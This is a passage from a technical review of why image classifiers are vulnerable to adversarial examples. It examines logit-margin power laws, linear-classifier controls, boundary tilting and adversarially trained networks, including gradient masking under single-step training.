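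The definition of adversarial error may be the reason. It is the difference between two accuracies, so each image the attack corrects cancels out one that it spoils. FGSM pushes every image away from its correct label, so it corrects very few. The least-likely-class attack doesn't use the correct label. Among images whose top two classes are nearly tied and include the correct one, the correct class will be ahead in about half, so this attack is about as likely to correct an image as to spoil one. The part of the error proportional to ε would then cancel, leaving a part proportional to ε², which is close to the measured relationship.

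One could check this by counting only the images that the model classifies correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024), a theoretical study of linear models, calls this quantity the boundary error. If cancellation is the reason, the exponent for boundary error should be about 1.

### Random numbers obey the same law

Cubuk and colleagues compared the margins of NASNet-A with those of five million sets of ten random numbers, drawn independently from a uniform distribution. The two margin distributions had essentially the same shape near zero. The researchers infer that training raises the correct logit enough for good accuracy, but does not correlate the logits strongly enough to change that shape.

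For random numbers between 0 and 1, the share of sets with a margin of at most t is exactly 1 − (1 − t)¹⁰. This gives 1.0% at t = 0.001, 9.6% at t = 0.01 and 65% at t = 0.1. The exponent is 0.98 over the first tenfold increase in t and 0.83 over the second, as the curve begins to flatten. A researcher who saw only these figures might mistake them for measurements of an image classifier.

The law holds under weaker assumptions than those used in the derivation. If the density q(t) of the thresholds is continuous and positive at zero, adversarial error is close to q(0)·ε for small ε, so B is 1 and the prefactor A is q(0). The logits need not be independent, and the sensitivity can vary between inputs.

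In terms of margins,

A = (density of margins at zero) × (average sensitivity of nearly tied inputs)

where sensitivity is the rate at which the attack closes the margin. The explanations disagree about what determines these two factors, and the exponent depends on neither. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about dimension is an example. If the density of margins stays the same, adding inputs raises the sensitivity and therefore A, while B remains 1.

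Cubuk and colleagues nevertheless rely on the shared power law to rule out depth and high-dimensional data as explanations. Their linear model is vulnerable, which is enough to show that depth is not necessary, whatever the model's exponent. Their argument against dimension fails because dimension could raise A in every model they tested. In their abstract for the ICLR machine-learning conference, they replaced their claim about the origin of adversarial examples with a narrower one, that distributions of logit differences have a universal form.

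Agreement between norms can be equally uninformative. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves that for a two-class linear model, changing the norm only rescales the ε axis. In the worked attack, every L₂ threshold is 1.6 times the corresponding L∞ threshold, so the two exponents must be equal.

### A model that would break the law

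The power law can fail for a model that has no inputs near its decision boundary, because q(0) is then zero. One such model is a nearest-neighbour classifier attacked on its own stored images. It gives each input the label of the closest stored image, so a stored image keeps its label until a perturbation brings it closer to a stored image of another class than to any of its own class.

Risse and colleagues found that, among 10,000 MNIST images, the two closest from different classes were 0.88 apart in L∞ distance on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. A nearest-neighbour classifier that stored those images and compared inputs by L∞ distance would therefore have no adversarial error on them for any ε below 0.44. For CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.27, so the error would be zero up to about 34/255. No power law can describe an error curve that stays at zero and then rises. New images could still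 fall near the boundary, so whether the law holds depends on the images attacked as well as on the model.

None of the controls in the 2017 study was this kind of model. The shuffled-label network came closest, since it correctly classified all the images used in the attack. But Cubuk and colleagues trained it only until it reached perfect accuracy, so the last images it learned had probably only just crossed the boundary, leaving some margins close to zero. Longer training might have widened those margins and produced a different curve.

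Networks trained to resist a particular ε are also good candidates. Risse and colleagues plotted error against ε for networks that combined adversarial training with a penalty on small distances to the boundary. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the slope changed at about 0.1, the ε used in training. They suggest that training may have moved the boundaries to just beyond that distance from the images. If so, fewer thresholds would lie below the training ε than above it. If strong enough, this effect would raise the exponent or leave a gap near zero.

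### The range of ε and the adversarially trained controls

The ImageNet exponents apply only to ε below 0.2, which is a fifth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Rounding pixels to whole numbers, as in ordinary image files, would erase such a perturbation. At ε = 0.2 the networks already had adversarial errors of 10 to 25 percentage points. If errors kept growing in proportion to ε, they would reach 100 points between ε = 0.8 and ε = 2, so the law must stop holding well before the usual test value of 8.

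Cubuk and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest that there are two mechanisms. At small ε the attack usually swaps the top two classes and error follows the power law, while at large ε error levels off. They offer no theory of the large-ε regime, although most research on defences is about perturbations of that size.

The limit also weakens the test on adversarially trained networks. The two ImageNet examples were less vulnerable than ordinary networks for ε between 0.2 and 32, but adversarial training gave them no appreciable protection below 0.2. At ε = 0.2, ordinary NASNet-A had a lower adversarial error than either of them. Both adversarially trained networks had also been trained against single-step attacks, which gives weaker protection than training against PGD. They had an ordinary exponent at small ε, but their vulnerability there was ordinary too, so the study did not test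 the law on a network that was robust in the range where the law is supposed to hold.

### What the prefactor contains

A similar issue arises with the power laws that describe how language models improve with size and training. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents across a wide range of data and model designs. The coefficients depend on the details and determine practical matters such as the best shape for a model, so Liu and Gore recommend studying them.

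The coefficient for adversarial error, A, has two factors that can in principle be measured separately: the number of near ties and the sensitivity. A network with ten times as many near ties as another, but a tenth of the sensitivity, has the same A. Adversarially trained networks are more robust but have more near ties, the opposite of what we would expect if small margins were the main cause of vulnerability.

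Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimated both factors using the L∞ version of the threshold formula:

ε̂ = (z_y − zⱼ) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓzⱼ‖₁

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class and zⱼ that of a rival. The numerator is the logit gap, and the denominator measures how fast an attack can close it. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced both, but the denominator much more, so the thresholds rose. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to the cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. The network makes more mistakes on attacked images, so training favours less confident answers.

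They also checked the formula against real attacks. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, it predicted an accuracy of 55.0%, and the measured accuracy under attack was 55.6% to 56.2%. For an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, it predicted 57%, but the measured accuracy was 95%. The linear approximation is therefore good enough for some perturbations well above 0.2, but it can fail badly for very large ones.

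*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) found the same reversal in a larger network, ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary version had 94.5% clean accuracy and 0% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The adversarially trained version had 74.0% and 41.5%. Yet its margins were much smaller, with a distribution that peaked at zero and few values above 5.

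Within the robust network, images with larger margins were more likely to still be classified correctly after an attack. Margins therefore help identify which images are at risk in one network, but they are a poor guide to which of two networks is safer. These accuracies show that a network can have more near ties and still be much harder to fool, but they don't measure A directly, because the attacks used perturbations well above the range of the power law.

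Seguin and colleagues also tested whether copying a robust network's margins would make another network robust. They used distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's logits, with only clean images. A student of the robust teacher kept 30.4% accuracy under attack. For a second student, they kept the robust teacher's logit values but assigned them to classes in the order given by an ordinary teacher, so the training targets had exactly the same margins. This student had 87.9% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. Its margins on new images may have differed from those of its targets, but the result is still strong evidence that a student needs the robust teacher's ranking of the classes for each image as well as its pattern of margins.

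A network's design also affects its robustness. Cubuk and colleagues also used an automated search to train 9,360 small CIFAR-10 networks and measured their accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8. Accuracy under attack was strongly correlated with clean accuracy but only weakly with the number of parameters. Even among networks with clean accuracy above 85%, it varied by 22 percentage points. The best design from a second search, which used PGD in training, reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 50.1% under PGD, compared with 87.3% and 50.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. An exponent fitted below ε = 0.2 gives no information about differences like these.

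### The entropy penalty

Cubuk and colleagues also tried to change the supposed cause directly. If small margins cause vulnerability, training a network to have larger ones should make it more robust. They added a penalty to the training loss:

new loss = old loss − λ · Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The sum with its minus sign is the entropy of the network's output probabilities. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes and zero when one class has all of it. Penalising entropy therefore pushes the network towards confident answers and larger margins.

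With λ = 4.5 on MNIST, the penalty improved accuracy under the least-likely-class attack, with or without adversarial training. It reduced a fully connected network's clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. A CIFAR-10 network trained with λ = 3 also became more robust to this attack and kept its clean accuracy of 94%. In the MNIST network whose margins were plotted, fewer images had small margins, but the density near zero still followed the same power law. This matches the account's prediction that the penalty lowers the prefactor without changing the exponent.

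But larger margins alone don't establish that the network became harder to fool. Scaling up a network's logits can lower its entropy while leaving every threshold unchanged, so a proper test would also report the sensitivity. The choice of attack is also a problem, because the least-likely-class attack is the one whose exponent the theory fails to predict.

The penalty did not significantly improve robustness to black-box attacks, which use adversarial examples transferred from another model. Gradient masking would produce the same pattern, and it is plausible here because the penalty makes a network very confident. Cubuk and colleagues dropped the penalty after this result and turned to network design.

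Label smoothing, the opposite intervention, can produce similar gains. It trains a network towards softened targets, such as 0.9 instead of 1 for the correct class, which discourages large margins. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) reports that it improves robustness, at least to gradient-based attacks, by making the logits less sensitive to the input. Shafahi and colleagues found that label smoothing alone made an MNIST network slightly less robust, because the margins shrank as much as the sensitivity did. Combined with random noise in the training images, it improved robustness considerably. Seguin and colleagues cite several studies that attribute the apparent benefit of label smoothing to obscured gradients. The white-box gains from the entropy penalty are therefore poor evidence that small margins are the cause.

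### Later measurements of thresholds near zero

The power law depends on how many inputs have thresholds close to zero, and later studies disagree about that. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured thresholds with a verifier, a program that can prove that no perturbation up to a given ε changes the answer. This avoids the usual worry that a better attack would have succeeded. They studied 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training, using up to 100 training images and 100 test images per network, and tested ε from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002.

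For 11 of the 12 networks, the thresholds were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. As ε approaches zero, a log-normal density falls to zero faster than any power of ε, so adversarial error would not follow a power law. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, the local exponent is about 2.4 where 2.3% of images fail and 3.3 where 0.13% fail, and it keeps rising as ε shrinks.

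This is weaker evidence against the law than it may seem. Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves and so is not very sensitive to differences at their ends. With 100 images, only two fall in the lowest 2% of the distribution. A distribution with a small positive density at zero could easily pass this test for log-normality.

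Their figures for individual networks on training images are mixed. In one network, 7% of images failed at ε = 0.012 and 34% at ε = 0.04, which gives an exponent of 1.3 with a standard error of about 0.3, compatible with the law. In another, none failed at 0.012 and 51% failed at 0.04. An exponent of 1 would imply about 15% at the smaller value, so the law clearly does not hold for this network over this range, though it might still hold at smaller ε with a very small prefactor.

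Thresholds in other networks follow other distributions. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) tested approximate thresholds against a normal distribution and found that it fit 25 networks but not 9 others. A normal density is positive at zero, so those 25 would have an exponent of 1 at small enough ε. In Bosman and colleagues' study, a log-normal distribution did not fit most adversarially trained networks, and it generally did not fit convolutional networks, however they were trained.

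A sample of 10,000 images per network would probably be enough to distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution in these small models. The lowest 1% would contain 100 thresholds, enough to estimate an exponent of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, whereas a log-normal distribution with the spread assumed above would give an estimate close to 3. Bosman and colleagues needed an average of about 3.5 hours of processor time per image, so verifying the sample would take about 35,000 hours for each network. A strong attack would take much less processor time but would give only upper bounds on the thresholds.

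## Linear classifiers

Cubuk and colleagues' linear model followed roughly the same power law as their deep networks, but almost any classifier would. Linear classifiers are useful as a control mainly because they lack depth, hidden features and curved decision boundaries.

One of the main explanations, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. This can be right only if linear models are vulnerable for some general reason and deep networks behave like linear models near real images. Other researchers have disputed both points.

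### Fitting a linear model fairly

Shafahi and colleagues' threshold formula is approximate for deep networks but exact for a linear model, so gradient masking is not a risk. The formula's gradients are the weights of each class, and for L₂ perturbations the denominator is the Euclidean length of their difference. FGSM is exact only with two classes, because with more its gradient mixes the directions towards several other classes. The formula also ignores the limits on pixel values. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so an attack restricted to that range can't make many of the changes the formula assumes, and the true threshold may be higher.

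The researcher should train the linear model on the same images as the network, with the same pixel scaling. They should also report the weight penalty, a term in the training loss that discourages large weights, because it can change the result severalfold.

Accuracy is harder to match. One can pick an easy task, such as telling 3s from 7s, on which a linear model is about 98% accurate, or limit the stronger model's accuracy. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) did the latter for networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, stopping training early where necessary so that all three had an error rate of about 35%. The two-layer network was considerably more robust than the one-layer network, and a third layer added little. However, a network stopped at 35% error is no longer a typical trained network.

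### How small changes add up

Suppose a two-class linear model has 784 inputs and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the correct class's score. Each pixel lowers it by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a total of 7.84. If the pixels move in random directions, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only √784 × 0.01 = 0.28. For an input with a score of 3, which means 95% confidence, FGSM would flip the classification but the random change would not.

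The ratio between the two shifts is √784, or 28. Fawzi and colleagues prove more generally that, to change a linear classifier's answer, random noise has to be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of inputs. If 1% of random perturbations are allowed to change the answer, their bounds put the factor between about 9 and 30 for 784 inputs. They measured a factor of 12 for a linear classifier that distinguishes 4s from 5s.

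Deep networks can also withstand random noise while being very vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial examples for about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images, up to five times as large as the adversarial one, and the answer changed for only 2.6% of the images. They prove that this happens in high dimensions wherever the nearby decision boundary is flat, as long as the image is some distance from it.

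The calculation explains why attacks change the score more than noise does, but not why 7.84 should be large compared with the original score. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with the number of inputs. Enlarging the digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, with weights of the same size, makes the attack change the score 51 times as much, but it also raises a score of 3 to 153. The smallest successful L∞ perturbation therefore stays at 0.038.

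They tested this on 3s and 7s with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Its error rate was 2.7% at both image sizes. The L₂ perturbation needed to make it misclassify 99% of test images rose from 4.6 at the smaller size to 31 at the larger, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

But enlarging a digit by interpolation adds pixels that mostly duplicate their neighbours. If the extra pixels carried no information about the class but still received weights of 0.1, the score would stay near 3 and the threshold would fall to 0.00075. The dimension argument therefore depends on whether training assigns weight to uninformative inputs.

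Results for neural networks contrast with Tanay and Griffin's. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and found that attacks became easier as resolution rose. The difference might come from the networks, or from detail that real high-resolution photographs contain and interpolated digits lack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks makes attacks easier at higher resolution. They also found that image classes occupy a shrinking share of the space as resolution rises, which violates a key assumption of most proofs that high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, likewise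 concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### The first linear controls

Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear softmax classifiers on MNIST with different weight penalties and measured the average per-pixel distortion an attack needed.

| Model | Distortion needed | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weakest penalty | 0.062 | 7.4% |
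| Linear, middle penalty | 0.10 | 9.4% |
| Linear, strongest penalty | 0.14 | 20% |
| Two networks with sigmoid hidden units | 0.058 and 0.065 | About 1.6% |

The linear model with the weakest penalty was about as vulnerable as the networks. Strengthening the penalty alone more than doubled the distortion needed to cause a misclassification, so a researcher could make linear models look as fragile as networks or much sturdier through the choice of penalty. These results are also a poor basis for comparing the vulnerability of the two kinds of model because even the best linear model made more than four times as many errors as the networks.

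Goodfellow and colleagues attacked linear models with FGSM at ε = 0.25, which is large but leaves MNIST digits readable. The attack raised the error of a linear classifier of 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, a linear softmax classifier reached 99.9% error, higher than the 89.4% for a maxout network (a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions).

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests whether the deep maxout network resembles a linear model. It uses adversarial examples made for the maxout network on two shallow models, the softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both erred, they gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. Across all the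 examples, the figures were 54.6% and 16.0%, but those mostly reflect how often each shallow model was fooled.

The 30-point gap is decent evidence that the maxout network's mistakes have a large linear component. But the RBF network, which is far from linear, still matched those mistakes 54.3% of the time, much more than the 11% expected from picking among nine wrong classes at random. Some of this agreement may come from wrong answers that are common in both models. If two unrelated models each called 70% of attacked digits an 8, they would agree at least 49% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues think the RBF network also has a strong linear component, since it agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time. Shared non-robust features, as in Ilyas and colleagues' account, would also produce agreement, whether or not the models are linear.

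### A linear classifier that resists attack

Tanay and Griffin built a linear classifier of large images that has no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity in many dimensions is not enough to cause them. Their images are 100×100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight all the pixels on the right equally.

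To change the model's answer, an attacker has to turn the right half of the image from black to mid-grey, which takes an L∞ perturbation of 0.5 or an L₂ perturbation of about 35. A person would no longer be sure of the class after a change that large. Small perturbations don't change the model's answer, even though it is perfectly linear and has 10,000 inputs.

Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is very artificial. Goodfellow and colleagues could reply that they only said a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. That claim still holds, but their stronger statement that linear models lack the capacity to resist attack is wrong, because a linear model can resist if the classes are far enough apart. The explanation is therefore incomplete without an account of which linear models are vulnerable and why.

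### Two ways for a boundary to be close

For a linear classifier that makes no errors on two equally common classes, the average L₂ distance from an image to the boundary is

average distance = ½ · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₂ · cos δ

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average images of the two classes, and δ is the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining those averages. The boundary can therefore be close to the images because the averages are close to each other or because the boundary is tilted. Fawzi and colleagues studied the distance between the averages, and Tanay and Griffin studied the tilt.

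Since cos δ is at most 1, no accurate linear classifier can have an average distance above half the gap between the averages, however it is trained. Fawzi and colleagues prove a version of this limit that also allows for errors. They illustrate it with 2×2-pixel images in which one class has a vertical line and the other a horizontal line, and the vertical images are brighter by 0.1 per pixel. A linear classifier can't detect the line's direction, because the average vertical image and the average horizontal image differ only in brightness. So it uses brightness, classifies every image correctly, and fails after an L₂ perturbation of 0.1. A quadratic classifier, which can multiply pairs of pixels, detects the direction and withstands perturbations up to 0.71. The linear model has only four inputs, so vulnerability doesn't require many dimensions.

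They conclude that classifiers are vulnerable when they are not flexible enough for the task. Their experiments with SVMs, on images scaled to length 1, support this for digits but hardly at all for photographs:

| Classifier | 4s and 5s: error | 4s and 5s: average smallest perturbation | Aeroplanes and cars: error | Aeroplanes and cars: average smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
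| Quadratic | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| RBF, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the nearest image of the other class was 0.72 away on average for digits and 0.39 for photographs. Deep networks are far more flexible than any of these classifiers, yet the two very deep ImageNet networks in the same study failed after perturbations of about 0.3% of the image's length. Low flexibility may be why linear models are vulnerable, but it seems unlikely to explain vulnerability in networks that can fit almost anything. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that better training might also help, in which case vulnerability would depend on what the classifier learns as well as what it can represent.

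### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin argue that a boundary can tilt far without losing accuracy if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. In one of their examples, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° reclassifies only 0.2% of points. If the tilt is away from the line joining the class averages, the average distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of what it was.

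They then showed that memorising noise can cause such a tilt. They replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise, so that a classifier could get every label right only by memorising. An SVM with a suitable weight penalty made some training errors and tilted by only 3°. Without a penalty, it fitted every training image and tilted by 87°, which by the formula above brings the boundary about twenty times closer to the average image. The adversarial perturbations became barely visible and looked like random noise, as they do for deep networks. Sanyal and colleagues proposed the same cause, memorised label noise, and this experiment shows it in a model with no hidden layers.

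Real digits gave a similar result. On 3s and 7s, the tilt grew from 4° with the strongest penalty to 83° with the weakest, enough to cut the average distance roughly eightfold. Test error was lowest at intermediate penalties. Preprocessing had an even larger effect. Tanay and Griffin tried whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, magnifying directions in which the data barely varied. The resulting linear classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but perturbations of around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to change its answers.

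These classifiers are all linear, have the same number of inputs and learned the same task, so neither linearity nor input dimension can explain why some are much more vulnerable to adversarial examples than others.

Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks suffer from a curved version of the same tilt, but they tested only linear models. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea by conjecturing that adversarial training removes tilt along low-variance directions. A tilted boundary lies close to images along directions in which real images hardly vary, so it should mainly produce adversarial examples that no longer look like real data. But Salvatore and colleagues point out that adversarial examples also exist within the natural variation of the data, so accounts of this type can't be complete.

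### Whether networks are linear enough

The other half of the linear explanation is that deep networks behave almost linearly near real images. Many image classifiers are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region to another, and applies it to lines between images and their FGSM adversarial examples.

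If the explanation were literally true, each image and its adversarial example should lie in the same region. But the lines connecting them crossed many regions. They also crossed more regions than lines of the same length in random directions, with a median ratio of 1.36 for ordinary networks. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so about a quarter of the lines crossed no more regions than the random ones did.

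Counting regions is a crude measure of nonlinearity, because a line could cross many region boundaries while the network's gradient barely changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line. The average error was more than 250%, and they consider the linear explanation's basic assumption false.

This is strong evidence that the gradient changes, but the attack may not depend much on those changes. In the example with 784 weights of 0.1, suppose every weight randomly rises or falls by 0.25 partway along the line. The gradient's error is then 250%, but the changes mostly cancel, for the same reason that random noise does. They change the attack's total effect of 7.84 by only about 0.7. Real changes in the gradient may not be random in this way, so the example shows only that the response can be nearly linear despite a large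 gradient error. Measuring the logit margin along the line would test linearity more directly.

Whether a network is linear enough seems to depend on the network and on ε. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's logits along the FGSM direction for one digit and saw long straight stretches. Shafahi and colleagues' linear formula worked well for a CIFAR-10 network but badly for an MNIST network at a much larger ε.

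Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions than ordinary ones. If being too linear caused vulnerability, they should have crossed more. A linear function is robust when its slope is gentle but not when it is steep, so a steep slope is a more plausible explanation for vulnerability than linearity.

### When the correct weights are known

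A problem with linear models of digits is that their adversarial perturbations are often visible. Tanay and Griffin note that the perturbation for 3s and 7s looks roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, so the attack partly turns one digit into the other. It is then debatable whether the result is an adversarial example or just a different image.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, avoid the problem by working with data whose true labels come from a known linear rule. They count a perturbation only if it leaves the true rule's score exactly the same. Under an L₂ limit, such an attack exists for an input x when

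ε · ‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|

where w is the learned weights and w⊥ is the part of them at right angles to the true weights. A model that has learned the true direction perfectly has no such part and can't be attacked in this way.

Anything short of perfection is risky in many dimensions. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution and scaled to a typical length of 1, the share of inputs open to attack is

2Φ( ε · √d · √(1 − m²) ) − 1

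Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights. With 784 input dimensions, ε = 0.1 and m = 0.99, an attacker can fool the model on 31% of examples. With a hundred times as many dimensions and the same m, the figure is over 99.9%.

This result seems to support the dimension argument only for some kinds of data. Normally distributed inputs form a single cloud with the true boundary through its middle, so most of them lie very close to the boundary when d is large. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem, the classes are far apart, and 10,000 dimensions do not make the classifier vulnerable. Vilucchio and colleagues also note that models which put weight on only a few input features can behave differently. Dimension seems to amplify errors in the learned weights when the classes are close together, and the size of those errors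 depends on the data and the training.

### What a vulnerable linear model rules out

The linear models of MNIST show that adversarial examples do not require depth, curved boundaries, or anything that happens in hidden layers, including superposition there.

It is much less clear that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reasons as linear models. Linear models can fail because the class averages are close together, because they have fitted noise, or because their weights are slightly wrong in many dimensions. The first cause may not apply to deep networks, which don't have to rely on class averages, but the other two might. The perturbations in Tanay and Griffin's unpenalised SVM look similar to those in deep networks, which hints at a shared cause, but many different causes could produce perturbations that look like noise. Deep networks that stay close to their own linear approximation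 during training offer a more direct comparison, because they have the same architecture as other deep networks.

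## Adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks have hidden layers, unlike linear classifiers, but are much less vulnerable than ordinary networks. Researchers can therefore test an explanation by checking whether adversarial training has also reduced the proposed cause.

If the supposed cause stays the same or grows after adversarial training, it probably doesn't determine how vulnerable a network is. The explanation based on small logit margins failed this test, because robust networks have more near ties than ordinary ones. If the cause shrinks, the explanation remains possible, but adversarial training changes many things at once and some of them may only be side effects.

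### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data, the inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can find the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training loop approximates it with PGD:

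1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within ε of the original.
2. Run PGD on each image while keeping the weights fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

Step 3 relies on Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds here, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in practice. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, so each weight update took seven extra gradient computations.

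In a two-class linear model, FGSM lowers the correct class's score by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training is ordinary training with that amount subtracted from each example's correct-class score. Suppose a pixel is always 0.05 above mid-grey in one class and 0.05 below it in the other. A weight w on this pixel adds 0.05|w| to the correct class's score, but FGSM with ε = 0.1 subtracts 0.1|w|. Training therefore pushes the weight towards zero, although the pixel predicts the class perfectly. Ilyas and colleagues would call this pixel a non-robust feature.

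Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy against 20-step PGD. Very small networks failed to learn under adversarial training and assigned every image to the same class, which makes them useless as controls.

### Networks that only look robust

Adversarial training takes much less computation with a one-step attack than with PGD. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet network this way, using the least-likely-class attack to perturb half of the images in each batch. At ε = 16, accuracy under this attack rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the clean accuracy of 77.6%. But under the iterative version of the attack, the network's accuracy was only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

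When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones. They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the perturbation is so predictable that the network can learn to recognise the label from it.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why one-step training can go wrong. A network can reach a low training loss by becoming robust, or by developing a loss that curves so sharply near each image that a single gradient step goes in a poor direction. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking. They attacked two versions of Inception v3, each with a clean error of 22%, at ε = 16:

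| Version | Error, one step | Error, random step and then one gradient step | Error, two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained against one-step attacks | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |

The one-step attack added less than 5 points to the clean error of the adversarially trained version, but taking a random step first raised that increase to about 43 points. For this network, a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient. The average gradient was also larger than in the ordinary version (0.17 against 0.10), so adversarial training hadn't flattened the loss around the images.

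A network like this can mislead a test of a proposed cause, because its vulnerability never fell much. Tramèr and colleagues also searched around each image for perturbations at right angles to one another that all fooled the network, which is one way to measure the dimension of the adversarial region. They found more than 50 for about 30% of images in the ordinary network, but none for about 80% in the one-step network at ε of 10 or more. The search used the same misleading gradients as the attack, so these results don't show that dimension falls with vulnerability, though a researcher who believed the one-step network was robust might conclude that it does.

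Masking may also explain some of the apparent advantage that Cubuk and colleagues' two adversarially trained ImageNet networks show at larger ε, since both came from single-step training.

Researchers can check for gradient masking during training by comparing the average loss on FGSM and PGD examples. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the gap stays small in PGD training but becomes large in single-step training once masking begins.

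A network's robustness also depends on the ε used in training. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value, so they drew a new ε at random for each image. Mądry and colleagues' networks did at least as well at smaller ε as at the training value, but the accuracy of their MNIST network dropped sharply just above it. The same control can therefore look robust or fragile depending on the ε used to test it.

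### The dimension of confident regions

Salvatore and colleagues used adversarially trained networks to test their explanation of adversarial vulnerability, which is that the set of inputs a network confidently assigns to a class has far too many dimensions. If they are right, these sets should have fewer dimensions in more robust networks and be farther from a random image.

The procedure for sampling the set for a class such as "truck" starts with an image of uniformly random pixels. It repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the log-probability of "truck", keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, and stops when the probability passes a threshold. Two methods estimate the dimension from up to a million such samples.

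One estimate is the participation ratio. If λᵢ is the variance of the samples along their i-th principal direction, then

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

This ratio equals k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, the ratio is close to 1.

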